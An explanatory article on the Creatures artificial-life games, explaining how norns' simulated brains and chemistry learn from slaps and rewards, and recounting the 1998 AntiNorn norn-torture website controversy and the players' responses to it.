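# Cruelty to Norns and Mourning for Tamagotchis: How People Treat Digital Pets

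## What was Creatures, and what did its players do?

*Creatures* is a series of computer games, begun in 1996, in which players hatch, teach and breed norns. Norns are small, furry, two-legged animals with simulated brains, body chemistry and genes. The games grew out of artificial life, the study and building of systems, often software, that behave like living things. A norn is also a digital pet, a toy or program that presents an animal-like being to care for. Players became attached to their norns, swapped them over the early web and wrote epitaphs on their tombstones. When a player known as AntiNorn tortured norns and put them online, many other players were outraged, and they argued over whether a software creature could have any rights.

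### The games and their makers

Steve Grand designed the first *Creatures* game at Millennium Interactive, a software company in Cambridge, England. He had only two A levels (British school-leaving exams) and had taught himself biology, according to Times Higher Education's *The self-taught star* (1998). Development took four years. Grand asked Dave Cliff, an artificial-life researcher at the University of Sussex, to evaluate the program, and Cliff was impressed enough to join the project as a consultant. The game was on sale in Europe by the end of 1996 and in the United States and Japan about half a year later, according to Cliff and Grand's *The Creatures Global Digital Ecosystem* (1999).

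Creatures sold well, reaching 600,000 copies by October 1998, according to Times Higher Education. Grand, Cliff and Malhotra assumed in *Creatures* (1996), a technical description written before the launch, that each user would run five to ten norns at a time. At that rate, 600,000 copies would mean three to six million norns, but only if every buyer kept playing.

*Creatures 2* followed in September 1998 and *Creatures 3* in November 1999. *Docking Station*, a free add-on released in 2001, let norns travel between players' computers through a central server. The series also included two simpler games for young children. While *Creatures 2* was in development, Sony bought Millennium's games business, and the people working on norns formed a new company, CyberLife Technology. Grand later left, and the remaining company took the name Creature Labs. It closed in March 2003.

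Nobody has released a full sequel since. The studio Fishing Cactus worked on a fourth game for several years and gave up in 2015. Spil Games bought the rights and announced a mobile version for 2017 but did not release it. The old games have been sold on Steam since December 2021. In 2025 Charlie Brooker, who had reviewed *Creatures* for a games magazine, used it as the model for Thronglets, the fictional game in the *Black Mirror* episode "Plaything", and Netflix turned Thronglets into a real game. A small group of players still makes new norns and objects for the originals and has held an annual festival since the mid-2000s. For the 2017 festival, one of them designed norns that draw energy from sunlight, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Artificial life finds a way*.

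*Creatures* was one of several digital pets sold in the 1990s. PF.Magic sold Dogz and Catz, on-screen dogs and cats that users could train to do simple tricks. The Tamagotchi, a Japanese pocket toy that beeped for food and attention, reached far more children, some of whom held funerals for it. Grand and colleagues thought *Creatures* differed from Dogz and Catz because its animals had neural networks and a body chemistry, both specified by genes. They also borrowed the games company Maxis's distinction between a game, which people play for a score or until they reach an end, and a "software toy", which has neither. *Creatures* was closer to a toy, since a player could fail only by letting the whole population die and running out of eggs. The rules therefore left the treatment of any single norn up to the player.

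### One norn's life

A new player of the first game started with six eggs, three male and three female, in a world called Albia. Albia is a disc-shaped planet of beaches, jungle and ocean, scattered with machines left behind by a vanished race called the Shee. The player put an egg in an incubator, and a baby norn hatched within a minute or two. In *Loading World*, a doctoral thesis about games of this kind, Mackie recalls naming his first norn "It" out of cynicism.

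In the game, the mouse pointer became a human hand, which was the player's only body. Players could use it to carry food and toys, wave to get a norn's attention, and stroke or slap a norn. In *Creatures 2*, they could not pick up a norn except to pull it out of the sea when it was drowning.

Players named a norn when they registered its birth. They opened a small program called the Owner's Kit and typed in the norn's name and details of its human owner. Registration produced a birth certificate, taught the norn its own name and gave the player a photograph album to fill. In a guide that Mackie quotes, Toby Simpson, the game's producer, warned players that an unregistered norn would get no picture and no final words when it died.

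Players taught a norn words by typing them while it looked at the object, usually several times. A norn could tell only classes of object apart, so carrots and cheese were both food. Mackie counts twenty such classes in the first game, where a human could distinguish at least forty-two kinds of object on the screen. A teaching computer taught verbs by acting out each one with a stick figure. A norn that had learned enough could respond to an order such as "Alice eat food", though it often didn't. *Creatures 2* added a second machine for feeling words, such as "lonely" and "frightened", so that a player could type a question and read a feeling in reply. A norn could say it was frightened only after learning the word from a player, a machine or another norn.

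Players taught a norn everything else with the hand, by tickling or slapping it. The journalist Mark Frauenfelder wrote in a 1998 *Wired* article, reprinted in The Magnet's *ARTIFICIAL LIFE*, that a tickle made a norn giggle and a slap made it cry out in apparent pain and surprise. Grand and colleagues describe the tickle and the slap as reinforcement signals, for reward and punishment respectively, that change what the norn is likely to do next.

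Slapping was an ordinary part of raising a norn. In the official manual for *Creatures 2*, the developers recommended treating norns like toddlers, punishing mistakes and rewarding them for getting things right. If a norn ignored an order, they suggested slapping it on the bottom and repeating the order. Every player who followed the instructions slapped norns, so the anger at AntiNorn must have had more to do with how much he slapped them and why than with the slapping itself.

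The Health Kit, another of the small programs that came with the game, showed a norn's drives on gauges. Drives are numbers that represent needs such as hunger or avoiding pain, and a higher number means a more pressing need. A player who slapped a norn could watch its pain level on a gauge.

In Albia, norns could die from poisonous plants, deep water or simulated bacteria, and a norn that never learned to eat would starve. The developers had also included a distillery, and some norns became alcoholics. Grendels, a hostile green-skinned species, hit norns and spread disease, and a norn that met one early in life might start hitting other norns. The developers left out stillbirths, which Simpson told The Independent "are not entertaining," so every egg hatched.

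In *Creatures 2* a norn reached adolescence after about an hour and a half and could then breed. Mating looked like a long kiss that ended in a pop. The female later laid an egg whose genes mixed those of both parents, with an occasional mutation. Norns took no interest in their young, so the player had to feed and teach each new generation. This got harder as the population grew, because norns in a crowd, Mackie found, preferred one another's company to the hand. A home computer of the time could run about ten norns before it slowed down badly.

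A norn that avoided every danger still died of old age, killed by genes that switched on late in life. Players and reviewers put the usual lifespan at nine to fifteen hours, counting only the time the program was running. After a norn died, the player chose a photograph for its tombstone in the game's graveyard and wrote a short epitaph.

This affected people who had not expected it to. Mackie's cynicism began to fade when It first said "Gavin", his own name, and the first death ended it. In *Nine hours to live in Eden*, Sharples (1998) reported that he caught himself talking to the screen, felt urgently responsible for the newly hatched norn and dreamed about the program that night, even though he was a professor of educational technology and had already read a technical paper on how the program worked. Four players whom *Wired* interviewed in 1997 described the loss of a first norn as sad,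 according to Fanlore, an encyclopedia that fans write about their own communities. All of these people cared enough to talk or write about the game, so they are a poor guide to how the average buyer felt.

Norns could also look very stupid. They walked into walls and kept walking so often that players named it the "wallbonk". The genome that came with *Creatures 2* was so faulty that some norns failed to eat, and a player known as Slink released a fix a day before the company did.

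Before the launch, Grand and the other developers watched norns that seemed to cooperate in playing with a ball, and chases that looked like "unrequited love". They wrote that it was very difficult to tell how much of this was genuine and how much was anthropomorphism, the ascribing of human thoughts or feelings to something that may not have them. Two years later, Sharples reported the ball games without this caution.

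The marketing made bolder claims. Grand and colleagues had written in their paper that "we do not claim here that the creatures are alive", but buyers read "create life on your PC" on the box, and a brochure quoted by Sharples told them to teach norns well "because they are alive". In the *Creatures 2* manual, the developers promised that a newborn norn "will feel pain, feel scared, bored and hungry". Taken literally, that is a claim about sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Being alive does not require sentience, since a cabbage is alive and presumably feels nothing. When players asked whether norns had rights, they were disputing a third property, moral status, which is the standing of a being whose interests count for its own sake. Life is probably the least useful of these three concepts, but Mackie reports that players' arguments about torture were in practice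 bound up with the question of whether norns were alive.

### Trading norns

Players could move a norn to another computer by exporting it, which removed it from Albia and saved it as a file. Anyone who received the file could import the norn into their own copy of the game. The file contained the norn's genes and what it had learned. Grand and colleagues hoped that norns sent by email would teach one another habits and even dialects of their small language. The file also included the registration details, so the developers warned players in the *Creatures 2* manual to think twice before entering a real name and email address.

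DigitalSpace retells a story from CyberLife staff about an early case in which a family in Australia contacted the company in a panic because their norn would not eat or respond. The family emailed the norn to England, where Grand examined its brain and found that a mutation had left it blind and deaf, so it could not learn to eat. He repaired the wiring and sent the norn back, and it lived out its lifespan of about ten hours. The story comes from a company with a product to sell, but the procedure it describes was real enough, and players later used it on their own initiative to treat norns that a person had damaged.

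Players met on personal websites and on alt.games.creatures, a public Usenet discussion board. Sharples counted more than 400 such websites by October 1998. He also reported that women and girls made up over 40 percent of users, which he connected with the game being about nurture instead of killing. Many of the sites belonged to a webring, a chain in which each site links to the next. Membership brought visitors, so players who objected to AntiNorn's site petitioned to have it removed from the ring.

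People posted stories and photographs of their norns on these sites and offered them for download, often with a short biography and a grinning portrait. Mackie traces the practice of calling these downloads "adoptions" to the AntiNorn affair. Players also wrote COBs, add-on objects such as toys, foods and machines that others could inject into their own worlds. Some set up a Norn Genome Project to decode the norns' genes before the developers had published the format, and one player crossed a norn with a grendel after CyberLife had called it impossible. Breeders produced nearly immortal norns, as well as some that starved because they were completely paralyzed. Fanlore lists a Rights for Norns Society among the groups that formed inside the newsgroup.

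Players were not always gentle. In a "wolfling run", the player hatches norns and then leaves them alone to survive or die, and fans consider this a respectable test of a breed. Grand was relaxed about what he saw. In a 1997 newsgroup post, preserved in a later thread titled *are they alive*, he told players that his norns were "clearly in safe hands" and teased some of them about their "barely ethical" genetic research. Sharples was less comfortable. In October 1998 he wrote that the game was an experiment in the ethics of artificial life, and he pointed to players who were already hacking mutations into norn genes. He did not expect Albia to remain a charming utopia with a million adolescents playing parent and God.

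## What happens inside a norn when it is slapped?

A slap raises the number that stands for a norn's pain. It also releases Punishment, a simulated chemical that makes the norn less likely to repeat what it just did. In their 1996 paper, Grand and colleagues described a network of simulated nerve cells that chooses the norn's actions and a simulated body chemistry that adjusts the network according to what happens next. Genes specify both, so the same slap can affect two norns differently.

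### The brain

The brain of a first-generation norn has about 1,000 neurons and about 5,000 connections. Zucconi, who made a short documentary about the game's AI, gives the exact number of neurons as 952. The neurons form nine groups, which the developers called lobes. Each neuron holds a number that rises when signals arrive and drifts back to a resting level when they stop. A connection passes a signal from one neuron to another and multiplies it by a weight, so connections with larger weights have more influence. With ten norns in the world, the program had to process about 20,000 neurons a second, or two updates a second for each neuron.

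Grand and colleagues simplified the norn's senses. When a toy lies in a norn's line of sight, the program switches on the neuron for toys, without simulating light entering an eye. Touch works the same way. Zucconi's list of sense neurons has one for a pat, one for a slap and one for a bump into a wall, along with others for facts such as "it is near me" and "it is my parent". Thirteen more neurons represent the levels of the norn's drives, including pain, hunger, loneliness, fear and anger.

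A norn attends to one object at a time. The neurons for different classes of object compete, and the norn looks at the object with the strongest signal and aims its next action at it. A noisy toy attracts more attention than a silent one, and a player can shift the norn's attention towards an object by typing its name.

The largest lobe has 640 neurons, which I will call concept cells after the developers' name for the lobe, Concept Space.

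Each of the lobe's 640 cells takes between one and four inputs from the senses and drives, and fires only when all of them are active. (Zucconi puts the maximum at three and adds that only one of them can be a drive.) One cell might fire when the norn is hungry and is looking at food within reach. The lobe draws on about 128 inputs, which allow some eleven million combinations of one to four, so the cells can cover only a tiny share. They start with random wiring, then connect to combinations that actually occur. Cells that Reward or Punishment repeatedly reinforces keep their wiring, while the others lose theirs and become free for new combinations.

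The last lobe has 16 cells, one for each possible action. The original game used only twelve of them, for doing nothing, pushing, pulling, stopping, approaching, retreating, picking up, dropping, speaking, sleeping, and walking left or right. By Zucconi's count, each cell has 128 connections that favor its action and 128 that oppose it. For each cell, the program adds up the signals in favor and subtracts the signals against. The norn then performs the action with the highest total. Together, the 16 cells have 4,096 connections, which are most of the connections in a norn's brain.

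The same action cell has different effects depending on the object. A norn plays with a toy by pushing it and eats food by pushing it, and pushing another norn can lead to mating.

### Drives, Reward and Punishment

A norn's body chemistry can include up to 256 chemicals. Each is an identifying number and a concentration, with no properties of its own. Genes determine which chemicals react, how fast, what they turn into, and which parts of the brain respond to them. The chemical that players know as Pain would work as hunger if the genes defined it that way.

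Norns learn through two reactions:

DriveRaiser → Drive + Punishment

DriveReducer + Drive → Reward

Drive raisers are chemicals that increase a drive, and drive reducers are chemicals that decrease one. Events in the world release them; a shower, for example, might release reducers for hotness and tiredness and a raiser for sleepiness. Whenever a raiser increases a drive, it also produces Punishment, which strengthens connections that count against the norn's recent action. A reducer produces Reward only if some of the drive is present for it to react with, and Reward strengthens connections in favor of the action.

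Because of that condition, a norn learns to eat when it is hungry and not when it is full. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a meal releases 10 units of hunger reducer and 3 units of sleepiness raiser. In a norn with a hunger level of 50, the reducer uses up 10 units of hunger and makes 10 units of Reward, while the raiser makes 3 units of Punishment. Reward exceeds Punishment by 7 units. In a full norn, the reducer has no hunger to react with, so the meal produces only the 3 units of Punishment.

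Concept cells let the norn distinguish eating when hungry from eating when full. A cell for "hungry, food, near" fires only at meals that bring Reward, so its connections in favor of eating grow strong. A broader cell for "food, near" fires at every meal and gets a mixture of Reward and Punishment. Both cells favor eating when the norn is hungry. When the norn is full, only the broader cell fires, and it favors eating less strongly.

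Norns have instincts, so they don't have to learn everything from experience. An instinct is a gene that rewards or punishes a particular action in a particular situation. Zucconi lists 19 in the first game, including one that favors eating when hungry and eleven that favor doing what the player has just asked. While the norn sleeps, the program runs through its instincts and adjusts the same connections that waking experience changes.

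Players who later examined the genes found that the link between a drive and Punishment could vary. Creatures Community Chat (2012), a players' blog, lists a gene that turns a chemical called AngerIncrease into Anger alone, and a mutated version that also produces Punishment. The blogger thought it debatable whether the mutation was good. Angry norns are unwelcome, but anger might sometimes be useful, and the mutation punishes a norn for feeling it. If the opposite change removed Punishment from a reaction that raises pain, the norn's pain would still rise, but it would learn nothing from that reaction. A single gene can therefore connect or disconnect a norn's pain and the learning that follows from it.

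### One slap, then twenty

Each connection to an action cell has a susceptibility, which determines how much Reward or Punishment can change it. Susceptibility rises when the connection is carrying a signal and the action cell is firing, and then it fades. This lets a slap that arrives a little late still affect the right connections. Take a bored norn standing beside a ball:

1. The concept cell for "bored, toy, near" fires. Pushing has the highest total, so the norn pushes the ball, and the connections between that concept cell and the push cell become susceptible.
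2. The player clicks on the norn's bottom. The sense neuron for a slap switches on, and the slap releases a raiser for the drive to avoid pain.
3. The raiser turns into pain and Punishment. The pain gauge in the Health Kit goes up.
4. Punishment strengthens the susceptible connections that count against pushing.
5. The total for pushing falls. If another action now has a higher total, the norn does that instead.

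The Creatures Wiki, an encyclopedia written by players, describes step 3 a little differently. It says that a slap from the hand causes both pain and punishment, while a hit from another creature mostly causes pain. If every blow worked through a drive raiser, a grendel's punch would teach a norn as effectively as the hand does. But Creatures Community Chat also describes a gene that adds Pain directly when a norn gets hurt, which would bypass Punishment. The released game probably used both routes. The accounts agree that a slap from the hand leads to Punishment.

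Each connection has a short-term weight, which multiplies the signal, and a long-term weight. After a slap, the short-term weight jumps and then falls quickly towards the long-term weight, which rises slowly to meet it. Grand and colleagues wanted to keep a norn from immediately repeating a bad choice, because whatever tempted it would probably still be there. They also thought that one bad experience might be misleading, so its lasting effect should be smaller. The long-term weight works roughly like a moving average of many experiences.

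Genes set the exact rates, so these numbers are only illustrative. Pushing the ball starts with a total of 100 and walking away with a total of 61. One slap adds 40 to the short-term weight against pushing. In each time step, the short-term weight closes 47.5 percent of the gap between the two weights and the long-term weight closes 2.5 percent. The gap halves at every step, and one twentieth of the jump remains permanently. The player waits for the weights to settle before slapping the norn for pushing the ball again.

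| Moment | Short-term weight against pushing | Long-term weight against pushing | Total for pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any slap | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Just after the first slap | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| One step later | 21 | 1 | 79 |
| Two steps later | 11.5 | 1.5 | 88.5 |
| After the weights settle | 2 | 2 | 98 |
| Just before the twentieth slap | 38 | 38 | 62 |
| Just after the twentieth slap | 78 | 38 | 22 |
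| After the weights settle again | 40 | 40 | 60 |

After one slap, the norn walks away because 60 is less than 61, but a step later the ball is attractive again. After twenty slaps, pushing settles at 60 and the norn leaves the ball alone even without a recent slap. With other rates, this change might take five slaps or a hundred.

The slaps add weight against pushing the ball, but the connections that originally led the norn to push it keep their full weight. Reward strengthens the connections in favor, so a patient owner would outweigh the old slaps without erasing them. At the same rates, offsetting the full 40 points would take twenty rewards. The owner would first have to get the norn to push a toy, perhaps by typing an order, because Reward has no effect on an action the norn never tries. Anyone who adopted a mistreated norn, such as AntiNorn's Slave, would face this problem, since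 an exported norn keeps what it has learned.

The pain fades much sooner. Creatures Community Chat's *Mapping the Norn genome* (2012) gives the decay setting for Pain as 56, on a scale where 8 means 0.4 seconds, 16 means one second and 248 means 52 years. Interpolating between the last two figures gives about 40 seconds for Pain. Players could change this setting with a slider in the Genetics Kit, a gene editor that CyberLife released after the game.

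Pain that fades on its own produces no Reward, at least in the reactions that Grand and colleagues describe, because Reward requires a drive reducer and ordinary decay does not involve one. So a norn that runs away after a slap doesn't learn from the fading pain that running helped.

### Slaps at random

According to the Creatures Wiki, a slap marks the norn's last action on an object as bad, and the word "no" has a similar effect once the norn understands it. A slap therefore teaches the norn something about that action even if the player had a different one in mind or was slapping without regard to behavior.

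Twenty slaps in quick succession teach the norn little about the ball. It stops pushing after the first slap, so the next one mainly punishes walking away, and later ones mainly punish whatever it tries after that. Suppose the susceptibility of the push connections halves between slaps and the norn never returns to the ball. The slaps then add 40, 20, 10 and so on to the weight against pushing, just under 80 in total. One twentieth of that, about 4 points, remains, whereas twenty well-timed slaps would leave 40.

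Random slaps spread over a whole day would have a different effect. They would fall most often on whatever the norn does most, so they should wear down its most common habits first, including useful ones such as eating when hungry. The norn chooses by comparing totals, so this uneven loss can change its choices, while an equal loss for every action would not. Each meal still brings Reward, and the eating instinct strengthens the habit during sleep, so whether the norn starves depends on how often the slaps come. The norn cannot learn to avoid the slaps, because no action makes them less likely.

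The hand is also one of the classes of object that a norn can notice. A norn slapped while approaching the hand should learn not to approach it, and a player would naturally describe the norn as afraid of the hand. But if the slaps continued while the norn was retreating, it would learn not to retreat either.

### From one object to another

Norns generalize in two ways. The simpler one occurs because they see only classes of object, so a slap for pushing a ball discourages them equally from pushing any other toy.

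The concept cells also let a norn generalize between classes. Grand and colleagues give the example of a norn that meets a new situation with features A, B, C and D. If the norn already has cells for D alone, or for A, B and D together, those cells can fire, and their connections carry what it learned earlier. A cell for B, C, D and E does not fire, because E is missing.

The slapped norn was bored and near a toy. The features "bored", "toy" and "near" make seven combinations: three single features, three pairs and the full set. If the norn had a cell for each, the slap would strengthen the connections against pushing from all seven. When the norn is later bored and near some food, the cells for "bored", "near" and "bored, near" fire again, so it carries over three sevenths of its reluctance to push, assuming equal weights. Pushing food means eating it, so a slap for playing with a ball can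 make the norn slightly less inclined to eat.

A real norn would have only some of these cells, depending on its past experience, so two norns could learn different things from the same slap. Later experience can correct a bad generalization. If pushing food brings Reward, the connections from cells that include "food" grow stronger. Grand and colleagues expected norns to learn such exceptions as long as cells for detailed combinations fired more strongly than cells for broad ones.

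### What changed in the later games

*Creatures 2* increased norns' instincts from 19 to 44, but its norns did not learn properly. *Peeking inside the mind of a norn* (Malkin, 2025) traces the discovery to Socrates, a norn that a player had engineered to be unable to learn. While experimenting with her, players realized that ordinary *Creatures 2* norns had broken learning too, and they developed new breeds to fix it. According to TV Tropes, a weaker, fan-edited source, the cause was an excess of reward and punishment signals. The game's manual told players to correct their norns with slaps, so some of those slaps probably raised pain without teaching what the player intended.

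Norns in *Creatures 3* have a larger brain, organized differently from the one in the earlier games. hello-robotto, a player who first wrote up the design for a university independent study, counts 15 lobes, with 20 drive cells, 13 action cells and 440 cells for combinations of up to three inputs. These combination cells change more easily while a norn dreams, which strengthens the effect of its instincts. The brain's structure could mutate in the earlier games, but the default genes in *Creatures 3* prevent this.

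According to Malkin, the genome that came with *Creatures 3* made new learning constantly overwrite old learning. A single unusual experience could therefore displace many ordinary ones, which the long-term weight in the first game was meant to prevent. Players changed this in a set of revised genomes called Creatures Full of Edits, where new experience adds to the old.

The *Creatures 3* brain also has a friend-or-foe lobe, meant to store a norn's positive or negative feelings about other creatures it knows. According to hello-robotto, the lobe does not work in the default game, so an ordinary norn cannot use it to store a dislike of a particular attacker. The revised genomes fix the lobe.

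### What the 1996 design leaves out

Grand and colleagues called their brain model "not an ambitious one" and "primitively Behaviorist", meaning that it learns by reinforcing responses to situations. They describe no mechanism by which a norn reports its own states. Its drives affect its decisions, and the player can read them on a gauge, but the program displays them, not the norn. In *Creatures 2* a norn could answer a question with a feeling word, but a program could produce that answer just by finding the highest drive and looking up the word for it.

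Norns don't plan either. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it responds to changes in both its outcome and that outcome's value. Suppose a norn has learned to push a button that dispenses food. Someone then poisons the food, and the norn eats a piece from the floor and falls ill. An animal that connected the button with the food, and the food with the illness, would stop pushing the button. The norn would mostly keep pushing it, because the illness changed the connections for eating and, apart from some spillover through shared features, not those for the button. It would stop only when pushing the button had itself led to enough Punishment.

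The paper also describes no way for a remembered object to raise a drive. When the slapped norn sees the ball again, its total for pushing is lower, but its pain and fear do not change. It avoids the ball without anything in its chemistry that corresponds to dread. The system could have supported such a link, because genes can make a neuron release a chemical when it fires. Grand and colleagues mention arousal as one function that this kind of wiring might control, and say they left it for evolution to discover. *Creatures 3* has a route from the action cells back to the drives, through what hello-robotto calls the response lobe, but this alone does not show that a norn anticipates pain.

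These omissions make a norn's behavior easy to misread, whether or not a rising pain level could amount to suffering. A lower total for one action would be enough to explain why a norn backs away from a machine, even if it seems to remember what happened there and fear a repetition. Grand and colleagues cautioned about anthropomorphism when describing the ball games and chases, and the same caution applies here. They had good reason for it, since they said they wanted to make creatures lifelike enough to satisfy the public, and they added a metabolism and an immune system partly because buyers would expect them.

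They found it hard to avoid such language themselves. Concept cells combine by adding and subtracting weighted signals, but to explain this they wrote an inner monologue for a norn facing a big green stranger, ending with "I think I'll try something else this time".

A norn's face can mislead a player too. A player called Lady Marava made a *Creatures 2* breed, the Confused Norns, in which a slap releases pleasant chemicals and a tickle releases a chemical that raises pain. She also reversed their facial expressions, so they look shocked when their chemistry registers happiness. Someone who slapped one and saw its shocked face would conclude that the slap had hurt it.

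## What did AntiNorn do, and how did other players respond?

AntiNorn was the screen name of an American player who beat and starved norns, posted pictures of them on a website called Tortured Norns, and let visitors download the norns. The site was running by the summer of 1998. Other players sent him death threats, petitioned against the site, tried to get its host to remove it, and took in his norns to nurse them back to health.

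Most of the details come from two accounts. One is Mark Frauenfelder's interview with AntiNorn for Wired's website, which survives as a slightly edited reprint, The Magnet's *The Norn Torturer*. Players wrote the other on several pages of the Creatures Wiki. Frauenfelder reported during the dispute, but AntiNorn's answers fill most of the article and his opponents get a few lines. The wiki's editors wrote after the dispute had died down and relied on AntiNorn's statements about himself for some points.

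### NornAbuse and Tortured Norns

The dispute began when someone calling himself NornAbuse wrote on alt.games.creatures, the players' newsgroup, that he loved to beat his norns for no reason. AntiNorn thought this was an obvious attempt to provoke angry replies, and he said it got them. Neither account identifies NornAbuse.

Slapping a norn was ordinary. The *Creatures 2* manual recommended it for disobedience, and at least one breeder, Lis Morris, designed a breed called the Boney Grendels to run away when a player spanked them. The wiki's article on norn torture opens with a dictionary definition of torture as severe pain inflicted "as a means of punishment or coercion". Read strictly, that definition fits the manual's slap better than NornAbuse's beatings, which had no purpose. Players evidently meant something else by the word, since the article also counts as torture engineering a norn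 to be always afraid or in pain, and throwing one to a pack of grendels.

AntiNorn wanted to see how the same people would react to a real website with pictures of abused norns and copies to download. He planned to keep it up for a few days, so he put it on GeoCities, a free host for personal pages. He announced it on the newsgroup as a site "dedicated to those who love to torture their norns". The response was so large that he left the site up.

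According to the wiki, AntiNorn went on to add more tortured norns, more pictures, COBs that helped other players torture their own norns, and recipes like "Breaded Hatchling Norn". Frauenfelder writes that AntiNorn beat a norn from the minute it hatched, starved it and handed it over to the grendels. Mackie adds that AntiNorn continually slapped his norns and taught them submissive language, and that they became withdrawn, cowardly and confused.

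Constant slapping would make a norn less inclined to do almost anything, so its learning system should have produced roughly this tendency to hang back. The norn's speech is weaker evidence of mistreatment, because AntiNorn could have taught a healthy norn to grovel.

### Slave

The first norn on the site was a female called Slave, whom AntiNorn had taught to call the hand "God". She had a genetic alcohol problem, and she arrived in a new owner's world with high levels of a poison called glycotoxin in her blood. According to the Creatures Wiki, the only remedy was to inject her with a large amount of glycogen and then keep checking her glycogen level. Real animals store sugar as glycogen, so the toxin presumably used up her reserves.

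The poison was urgent, but a player who knew about it could treat it in minutes by using the Science Kit, a program that came with the game, to inject chemicals into the norn. The effects of the beatings would take much longer to undo, with repeated rewards. Neither treatment would change her drinking, which was genetic. Her new owner could keep her away from alcohol, but to avoid passing the problem on, they would have to edit the genome or stop her from breeding.

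Many people apparently did neither. In a later description of Slave, AntiNorn wrote that just about every norn lover had imported her and "unwittingly mated to create abnormally drunk children". He enjoyed thinking that her rescuers had "tortured generations of newborns this way". Nobody can check how many people imported her, but the mechanism is sound. If a single gene caused the problem, each of Slave's children had roughly an even chance of inheriting it.

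AntiNorn also wrote that visitors to the original site could listen to Slave being slapped to death. She could still be offered for adoption because anyone could copy her file, so one Slave could die in AntiNorn's Albia while any number of others recovered elsewhere. But nobody could rescue her the way someone rescues a dog, because adopting Slave gave one copy a better life and left the original file on the site for the next visitor.

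Other players have called the hand "God" too. SplurgyA, a fan, posted a long history of the series on Reddit. In the comments, a new player said the highlight of the game so far was ruthlessly beating a grendel to protect the norns while the grendel repeated "grendl dislike god". One reader found this so funny that they thought about getting the game. Another pointed out that grendels are just norns that punch when they try to hug, and so "are trying to love your Norns".

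### Dating the interview

The reprint's dateline is garbled ("6 December 30, 1998"), but the interview cannot have taken place at the end of December 1998. AntiNorn told Frauenfelder that he foresaw no major changes to his site until *Creatures 2* came out, and the game went on sale in the United States on August 28, 1998 and in Britain in September.

He also said that he had been playing *Creatures* for a little over a year. The game reached the United States around the middle of 1997, so an American who bought it immediately could have said this no earlier than about July 1998. Together, the two remarks suggest that the interview took place in July or August 1998. If he started with a European copy, which was on sale by the end of 1996, it could have taken place several months earlier.

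The article probably appeared soon after the interview. Frauenfelder mentions writing about norn breeders "a couple of weeks ago", and if he had published in December he would surely have noticed that the sequel was already on sale. Tortured Norns must have opened some time earlier, since AntiNorn had already received hate mail and heard from other torturers, and someone had started a petition against him.

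### Sailor or marine?

AntiNorn told Frauenfelder that he was a "hard-core Internet addict" in his late twenties who was serving in the US Navy. Steve Grand also believed he was in the Navy, but Mackie calls him an ex-marine. The Marine Corps is a separate service within the Department of the Navy, so Mackie could easily have confused the two.

His own statement is the best evidence available, but he was anonymous and deliberately playing a villain, and nothing in the article indicates that Frauenfelder checked his claim. Grand's belief may not be independent support, because he could have read the interview.

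### AntiNorn's reasons

AntiNorn gave Frauenfelder several reasons for the site. He wanted to see what people would do. He was bored with the other *Creatures* sites, 95 percent of which he dismissed as cute pages full of cure-all COBs and norn romances. He thought players had exhausted the "love, nurture, and breed" side of the game and breeders needed a new challenge. He also found being "the bad guy" too fascinating to give up.

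Frauenfelder asked AntiNorn whether he enjoyed torturing norns. He said yes, but that he also enjoyed everything else about the game, including rehabilitation. Other torturers occasionally wrote to him, and some of their emails gave him the creeps.

Grand thought AntiNorn ran the site "with his tongue firmly in his cheek". The original plan, a few days on a free host, fits a prank. But AntiNorn kept Tortured Norns going long after he got the reaction he wanted, probably because he had come to enjoy the role. He also wrote an article called "A definition of Norn Torture?" that used real-life analogies to examine how norn keepers treated their norns and how they treated him.

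By the time of the interview, he had concluded from his experiment that most "so-called 'loving'" players were vindictive, hateful people without a firm grip on reality. But he had collected his evidence by provoking them, and the angriest players had the most reason to write to him. He conceded that quite a few others had learned genetics and COB writing to treat his norns, and said he had learned from talking to them.

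### Death threats

AntiNorn began receiving threats by email almost as soon as he announced the site. Frauenfelder printed one in full. Its writer promises to chain AntiNorn to a wall and beat him, bring in friends to beat him more, inject him with painful chemicals, starve him almost to death and then kick him back out into his own "sick world". The writer wants to teach him "how the little innocent defenseless norns feel".

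AntiNorn's norns suffered beatings, attacks by grendels, poison and starvation. The threat has an equivalent for each, so its writer had evidently paid attention to the site. Strictly speaking, it is a threat of torture, since it leaves open whether the victim survives, though Frauenfelder presented it as a death threat.

Nobody knows how many threats AntiNorn received, and only he could have counted them. Frauenfelder refers to threats in the plural, the wiki's editors report that AntiNorn claimed several, and Mackie mentions one. AntiNorn also said that much of his mail was too foul to print even on Tortured Norns. Apart from the text in Frauenfelder's article, all of this information comes from AntiNorn.

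AntiNorn also said that a large majority of the people threatening him were between 12 and 16, and that this was the only thing about the threats that disturbed him. He did not explain how he knew their ages. Children often give their ages in emails, and the game had many young players, so the claim is believable, but it is only his impression. Sharples had expected trouble from a million adolescents playing God, but AntiNorn, who was tormenting the norns, was a man in his late twenties, and if he was right about the senders' ages, adolescents were threatening to torture him for it.

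The newsgroup could be harsh about smaller things too. In *Long ago and far away*, a thread of memories begun by snowcalico (2004), two former regulars regretted how they had behaved around that time. snowcalico had been "a brat" and wanted to apologize to people who were long gone. The other, SnornL, had taunted one player so persistently that a different player left the group. Neither was talking about AntiNorn, but their confessions suggest that some of the hostility he met was simply how teenagers on the newsgroup wrote to one another.

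According to the wiki, many players did no more than express disgust in public. Others kept out of it. One person who commented on SplurgyA's history had heard of the "norn torture corner of the internet" at about age ten but never got involved and preferred to look after their own norns. Another had felt almost nothing except frustration when norns died. People like these left little trace in 1998, so the surviving record makes players look angrier than they probably were.

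### The petition and the protest groups

In the best-documented protest against norn torture, Eagle Woman, who coordinated a site called the Creatures-United Tribe, started a petition to remove Tortured Norns from the Worldwide Norn Association webring. Her stated reason was that children who followed the ring's links to the site would suffer "emotional child abuse".

She told Frauenfelder that she had 60 signatures so far. It is fairer to compare that number with the few hundred people who ran *Creatures* websites than with the hundreds of thousands of copies the game had sold. The owner of the ring had not removed the site.

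AntiNorn thought the petition had not done better because many people on the newsgroup believed Eagle Woman wanted his site off the web altogether. Some of her own supporters, he said, were advertising the petition that way. If he was right, some players who disliked the site still thought he should be free to publish it. He added that Eagle Woman had never contacted him, and that he would probably have left the ring if she had explained her concerns and asked him to. That was easy to say afterwards, and Frauenfelder does not give her reply.

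The wiki's editors say that other players tried at various times to get the whole site taken down by claiming that Tortured Norns broke the guidelines of its host, GeoCities. AntiNorn told Frauenfelder he was surprised that GeoCities had never contacted him about the content. Either the complaints came after the interview or GeoCities ignored the early ones.

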